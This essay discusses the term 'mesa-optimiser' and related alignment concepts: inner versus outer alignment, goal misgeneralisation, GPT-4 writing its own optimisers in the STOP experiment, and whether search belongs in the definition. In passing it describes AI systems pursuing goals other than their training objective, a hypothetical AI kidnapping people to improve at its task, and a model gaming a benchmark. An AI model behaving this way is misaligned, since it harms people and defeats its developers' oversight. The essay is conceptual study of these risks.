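| Attention layers set by hand | No | No | No | No |
| Trained attention layers | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

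## Whether the concept stays useful if every engineered optimiser counts

One could accept the argument about A* and its conclusion that nearly every optimiser is a mesa-optimiser, rather than narrow the definition. The obvious objection is that "mesa-optimiser" would then mean little more than "optimiser".

### The charge of emptiness

If 999 of every 1,000 optimisers are mesa-optimisers because something searched for them, learning that a particular optimiser is a mesa-optimiser adds almost no information, only log₂(1,000 ÷ 999), or about 0.0014 bits. Under a narrower definition that admitted only one optimiser in 100, the same fact would add about 6.6 bits.

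If every engineered optimiser counted, saying that a new model contained a mesa-optimiser would also no longer be a useful warning, because the same would be true of a satnav.

Counting every engineered optimiser would also eliminate one of the remedies in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues write that developers might not need to solve the inner alignment problem, because they might be able to prevent mesa-optimisers from occurring. That hope is sensible if the term covers only searches that arise unintentionally in training. If it also covers engineered optimisers, preventing mesa-optimisers would require developers to give up gradient descent, and with it the training they wanted to make safe.

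### "Mesa" as a relation

The main reply is that "mesa-optimiser" describes a relation between two things, as "child" does. Everyone is somebody's child, but it is still informative to learn that Ana is Maria's child. Similarly, calling the delivery planner a mesa-optimiser is not very informative, but calling it a mesa-optimiser relative to a programmer who selected for speed identifies the two objectives to compare.

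The charge that the concept is empty applies only to the claim that some base optimiser or other found a given optimiser, which is true of nearly every optimiser. The claim that a particular base optimiser found a particular optimiser is false for most pairs. For instance, the programmer who chose the delivery planner is not the base optimiser of the Sokoban agent.

This reading fits the idea of levels behind the prefix "mesa-". Astral Codex Ten defines a mesa-optimiser as "an optimizer one level down from you". The forum post *My naive take on Risks from Learned Optimization* drops the prefix and uses the terms parent and child optimisation processes, with examples such as evolution and the human brain, or a teacher and a student. It suggests that a child process is more likely when the parent can't fully solve a problem itself or would have to produce too many separate policies. For the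 same reason, it was worthwhile for the programmer in the earlier example to write a planner for 20 towns but not for two.

The relation matters for safety because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the safety properties of a base optimiser may not carry over to the mesa-optimiser. For example, a programmer knows not to send a tall lorry under a low bridge, but a route planner that minimises only distance has no data on bridge heights and will choose that road whenever it is the shortest. Similarly, gradient descent changes only a network's parameters, but the network it trains may control a robot.

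The reply requires people to name the base optimiser when they call something a mesa-optimiser. Researchers usually leave it out because their readers assume it is gradient descent. That assumption probably explains much of why calling A* a mesa-optimiser sounds absurd, since gradient descent did not find A*.

### When outer alignment becomes inner alignment

If the programmer is a base optimiser, the training algorithm is a mesa-optimiser and the loss is its mesa-objective. A mismatch between the programmer's goals and the loss is normally called a failure of outer alignment. Under this reading, it is a failure of inner alignment, which is defined as a mismatch between a base objective and a mesa-objective.

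Edouard Harris proposed treating the designer as the base optimiser in a reply to Hubinger's 2020 post on terminology. In Harris's version, a researcher wants to optimise for L and builds an agent, which ends up optimising for L′, which may differ from L. If the agent builds a sub-agent, that may optimise for L″. Harris would use "inner alignment" at both steps. The reply was that gradient descent isn't an agent in any meaningful sense, so it doesn't help much to picture a trained model as its sub-agent. But Harris's relabelling doesn't depend on that picture.

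Another reader of the 2019 paper reached the same view and concluded that whatever can make a mesa-objective differ from the loss can also make a loss differ from human values, so attempts to learn those values from data may fail in the same way. For example, developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then use its predictions as the reward. If the answers people preferred were also mostly the longer ones, the reward model could learn to favour length. This resembles the mistake with the red doors, although it is usually called a failure of outer alignment.

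The same reader also suggested, more ambitiously, that if people had a reliable way to check that an AI system has some desired property, they could give the system that procedure to check every optimiser it created. A solution to outer alignment would then solve inner alignment too. This works only if the same check is possible one level down, and often it isn't, because people can't read a trained network's objective the way they can read a loss.

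Outer alignment compares the loss, which is written in a file, with an upper objective that is in people's heads and hard to state. In inner alignment, the loss is the upper objective, and the lower one is somewhere in the network's parameters. The designers of the maze agent wanted it to leave the building. To check whether a reward for reaching doors suits this aim, they can run the reward function on a door that opens into a cupboard and see that it returns 1. No such function exists for the trained agent's objective, so they have to put the agent in a maze with blue doors and watch it, or analyse the inner workings of its network.

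The fixes also differ. The designers can correct the reward by changing a line of code and training again. They might try to correct the agent's objective by adding blue doors to the training mazes, but they can't be sure which objective the next round of training will produce.

This contrast holds only if somebody wrote the loss. Hubinger and colleagues compare the inner alignment problem to the "reward-result gap", Jan Leike and colleagues' earlier term for the difference between a reward model and the objective a system appears to pursue. In that earlier work, the reward model was itself learned. When training produces both the reward and the agent, people have to infer both objectives, so the outer problem loses its advantage.

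Some failures don't clearly belong to either inner or outer misalignment. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* considers an AI system that kidnaps people to get better at answering questions. One could blame the reward function for not forbidding this, or the training process for producing a system that went so far beyond its task. The essay recommends deciding how to divide responsibility between the two. That is also good advice for a long chain of optimisers, where it needs to be clear which part was supposed to account for a given problem.

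### Comparing objectives at two levels

If the word is informative because it relates two objectives, the two must be comparable. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* questions whether they are. A base objective ranks systems, whereas a mesa-objective ranks the actions open to one system, so it is unclear how the two could agree. In the delivery example, the programmer ranks programs and the planner ranks routes.

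One can compare the two objectives through behaviour, by scoring the planner's chosen routes on the programmer's criterion. By that test, the objectives agree in the villages but not in town. Hubinger's 2020 definition of inner alignment has this form, since it depends on how the best possible policy for the mesa-objective would fare under the base objective.

This gives "agree" a meaning, but the essay's further objection is harder to answer. Robust alignment requires the two objectives to agree in every kind of situation, which the essay calls an odd, extreme case at best. Any planner that omits something the programmer cares about will choose a bad route somewhere. A measure of how closely the two objectives agree would therefore be more useful than a yes or no.

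A forum post from 2020 proposed such a measure. It defines an optimiser's capability as its average improvement on its own objective in the long run. The alignment between two levels, α, is then

α = improvement in the base objective ÷ improvement in the mesa-objective

so the capability of the base optimiser equals α times the capability of the mesa-optimiser. The post's main example has a person as the base optimiser and gradient descent as the mesa-optimiser. Its author argued that gradient descent doesn't really minimise the loss. It stops wherever all the slopes are zero, even if a lower loss is possible elsewhere, so its true objective would be the total size of the slopes.

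Suppose two training runs start from different parameters, both with a loss of 8 and a total slope of 10. Both eventually reach a slope of zero, so the long-run improvement in slope is 10 for each. Loss falls to 1 in the first run, an improvement of 7, and to 5 in the second, an improvement of 3, so α is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. By this account, the two runs were equally capable, and the first was better aligned with what the person wanted.

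The example fails because gradient descent doesn't minimise slope. Near the top of a hill in the loss, the slopes are almost zero, and gradient descent moves from there to steeper places. The author later said that the proposed form of the mesa-objective was wrong. The value of α also depends on the units, since counting each unit of slope as ten would divide α by ten. The loss therefore remains the better candidate for gradient descent's objective, though the idea of scoring one level's success by the other level's criterion doesn't depend on this example.

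Even a sound measure could mislead if people assumed that a low score was always bad. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting an AI system to care only about that function. The essay argues that a loss need not reflect people's wishes directly, because its function is to shape the network, and it could do this well without being a goal that anyone would want the network to adopt. Similarly, a route planner that minimises minutes contains nothing about the firm's profits, and the firm has no reason to want it to. The planner only has to choose routes that the firm would accept in the places where its vans go.

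### Solvers that language models write

A trained system that writes an optimiser is a harder test for the relational reading. People write a training algorithm, the algorithm trains a language model, and the model writes a solver. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example that used GPT-4. The experiment started with a short program, the seed improver, which takes in another program and a utility function that scores programs. It prompts the language model several times for a better version and returns the best one. The researchers then ran the seed improver on its own code.

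The language model proposed several strategies for improvement. One was beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising candidates at each step and extends only those. Others were genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the best candidates, and simulated annealing. On a small set of tasks, the improved improver produced significantly better programs than the seed improver did. The language model's parameters did not change.

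All three strategies are optimisation algorithms, but their base optimiser isn't obvious. Gradient descent trained the language model, but it never compared a program that used simulated annealing with one that used beam search. Its connection to the strategies is indirect, like evolution's connection to A*.

The language model itself is a better candidate for a mesa-optimiser if it considered several algorithms before writing one. If it reproduced a method common in its training data, it was more like a programmer who copies A* from a textbook. We can't tell from its output alone which happened.

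The seed improver fits the glossary's definition best, because it compares algorithms by an objective it is explicitly given. But it contributes rather little optimisation; an improver that keeps the best of eight proposals adds about 3 bits of selection. As with the programmer's shortlist of three, most of the optimisation lies in producing good candidates, which the language model does here.

An improver in STOP works towards whatever utility function its user supplies, so people specified the aim even where the language model wrote the search. Since the task was to improve programs, Hubinger and colleagues would presumably call this meta-optimisation.

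In ordinary use, the language model may have to choose the objective as well. If a firm asks it for a program that finds "good routes", the model has to decide whether good means short, fast or cheap. One can trace the source of the objective by asking what would have to change to get a different one. If the firm had asked for fast routes, a competent model would have written a planner that minimises travel time, so changing the request would be enough. If the request doesn't specify what "good" means, the choice depends on the model's training, and a different model might have chosen differently.

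| Link in the chain | How the objective passes down | Where people can find the lower objective |
|---|---|---|
| People to training algorithm | People write a loss | In the training code |
| Training algorithm to language model | Training selects parameters by their output | In the model's behaviour and parameters, if it has an objective at all |
| Language model to solver | The model writes the objective into a program | In the solver's code |

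The last link is unusual because people can read the optimiser but not the system that produced it. A programmer can tell from the solver's code that it counts kilometres, but not why the model chose kilometres or what it will choose next time.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes AI systems that research how to make other AI systems safer, a setting in which the chain could become longer still. Part of its case for starting with problems such as deception is that public benchmarks already exist, so experimenters can measure success by proxy. If an automated researcher devises a new training procedure, that procedure is an optimiser, and it will train another model. The experimenters would select the procedure by its benchmark score, although they want an honest model. A procedure could raise the score by teaching the model to recognise the benchmark. Human researchers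 guard against this partly by checking that a fix also works outside the conditions in which they developed it, which *Automated alignment researchers* includes as a step in the usual research cycle.

The terms "inner" and "outer" don't describe such a chain well, because it has more than two gaps between objectives. It is clearer to name the two levels in question and say whether anyone wrote down the lower objective.

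### Proposals to replace or loosen the term

Barnett, who denied that people are mesa-optimisers, preferred a different term, "malign generalisation", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It refers to a system trained with one objective that, once in use, causes something so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. Barnett argued that until researchers understand a phenomenon well, they should describe what they observe instead of relying on a theory that may be mistaken.

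When a commenter asked for a realistic example without mesa-optimisation, Barnett didn't have one ready. He argued instead that if people are dangerous and are not mesa-optimisers, then a system needn't be a mesa-optimiser to generalise in a malign way. The argument is valid, but it will persuade only those who already share his view that people are not mesa-optimisers.

"Goal misgeneralisation" has since become a common name for a similar problem. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used it in 2022 for agents that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Also in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues applied the term beyond reinforcement learning, including to language models. The term requires a system to behave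 as if it had a goal, but the system need not search.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Mikulik wanted to keep the claim that a trained agent's goals generally differ from the reward, and he named this claim "Mesa≠Base". He regretted that the 2019 paper had tied it so closely to the claim that such agents are optimisers. He argued that any account that accepts goals at all must allow a system's goal to differ from the criterion used to select the system.

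Shah, who also took part, distinguished three levels of generality. A system might generalise badly in any way at all, generalise badly in a way that makes sense as the pursuit of a different goal, or contain an explicit search, world model and utility function. He feared that readers of the 2019 paper would worry only about systems with explicit search, and he wanted them to test their safety proposals against the wider class of systems that pursue a different goal. Mikulik agreed and admitted that he usually meant this wider class when he said "mesa-optimiser", though he called this loose usage "sinful".

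Mesa≠Base makes the dispute over whether A* counts as a mesa-optimiser much less important, because the delivery planner's objective differed from the programmer's criterion whatever we call the planner.

A different proposal distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser chooses each action by working out which one scores best on some objective. An amortised optimiser relies on work done earlier, as when the van's driver used a table of first turns that A* had computed in advance. A network that learned to imitate A*'s routes would also be amortised. AlphaZero combines the two, because its tree search is direct while its network gives quick estimates learned from past games.

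The term "direct optimizer" differs from "mesa-optimizer" in not referring to a base optimiser, although a reader remarked that the two sounded almost exactly alike. A* is a direct optimiser no matter what produced it, so the term avoids the dispute over whether a programmer counts as a base optimiser. For the same reason, it can't be used to express the worry that an objective has changed between a base optimiser and the optimiser it produces.

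In another discussion, a commenter who had begun to doubt that "mesa-optimiser" was a useful term suggested calling any capable trained system a "competent policy" and stating separately whether it searches, learns, does both or does neither. The commenter also asked whether "mesa-optimiser" would still apply to a system that gradient descent updated every minute, or every hour. This matters because the original worry depends on the mesa-objective having time to cause harm before the base optimiser corrects it. A system updated every minute can do less damage between updates, though it could still do harm that takes less than a minute.

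| Term | Requires internal search | Requires a goal | Refers to what selected or trained the system | Applies to the delivery planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimiser, 2019 glossary | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the programmer is a base optimiser |
| Mesa≠Base | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malign generalisation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No | Yes, judged by behaviour | Yes | No |
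| Direct optimiser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competent policy | No | No | Yes | No |

The planner falls outside three of the terms because nobody trained it.

### The case for keeping search in the definition

Hubinger has defended the narrow sense. When a reader of his 2020 post asked what he meant by a mesa-optimiser, he said he meant something that mechanically carries out a search. He thought people probably counted but were not a central case. A collection of rules of thumb would not count unless the rules guided planning.

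One reason to keep the narrow sense is that search may make a wrong objective much more dangerous. In a later forum exchange, a defender of this sense said that generalisation errors without a learned optimiser didn't seem a huge problem, whereas a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong goal could end the world. The other participant replied that any AI system that does a task well is in some sense optimising for it. The defender then distinguished between remembering which actions did well in similar situations and predicting the consequences of each action and ranking them. That distinction seems sound, because a system that predicts and ranks can arrive at a harmful plan that never occurred in training, while one that relies on memory is more likely to repeat something familiar.

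It doesn't follow that systems without search are harmless, since a learned habit can also do serious damage in the wrong place.

Another reason is that if dangerous models do contain a search, researchers may be able to separate a model into parts and examine its objective directly. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post thought, though with some uncertainty, that all the models they were most worried about probably did some sort of search, at least to the extent that people do. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the 2019 sense.

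The Sokoban agent gives each side some support, because researchers found the parts of its network that build and compare routes but no single part that holds the objective. It would be rash to rely on a method that works only if a model's objective can be found in one place.

These are all reasons for requiring search, but they don't help to exclude A*, which searches more plainly than any trained network does. The dispute with Barnett and Shah is about what counts as an "optimiser", which is separate from the objection that "mesa" becomes empty if every engineered optimiser counts. Someone can therefore insist on search and still accept that programmers are base optimisers.

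### Recent usage

An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, still uses the 2019 glossary's definition of a mesa-optimiser. It describes gradient descent finding such a model in training, so a student would be unlikely to think of A*.

In research on in-context learning, "mesa-optimisation" has come to mean a transformer fitting a small model to the examples in its prompt. The mesa-objective may be just a squared error that does not conflict with the training objective, and the transformer need not act in the world.

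The 2025 MesaNet paper extended the word "mesa" to a hand-written optimiser by calling a component with a hand-written solver a "Mesa layer".

Work on agents has instead moved towards a narrower term. In the same year, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called their Sokoban network an "agentic mesa-optimiser" to distinguish it from transformers that only fit regressions.
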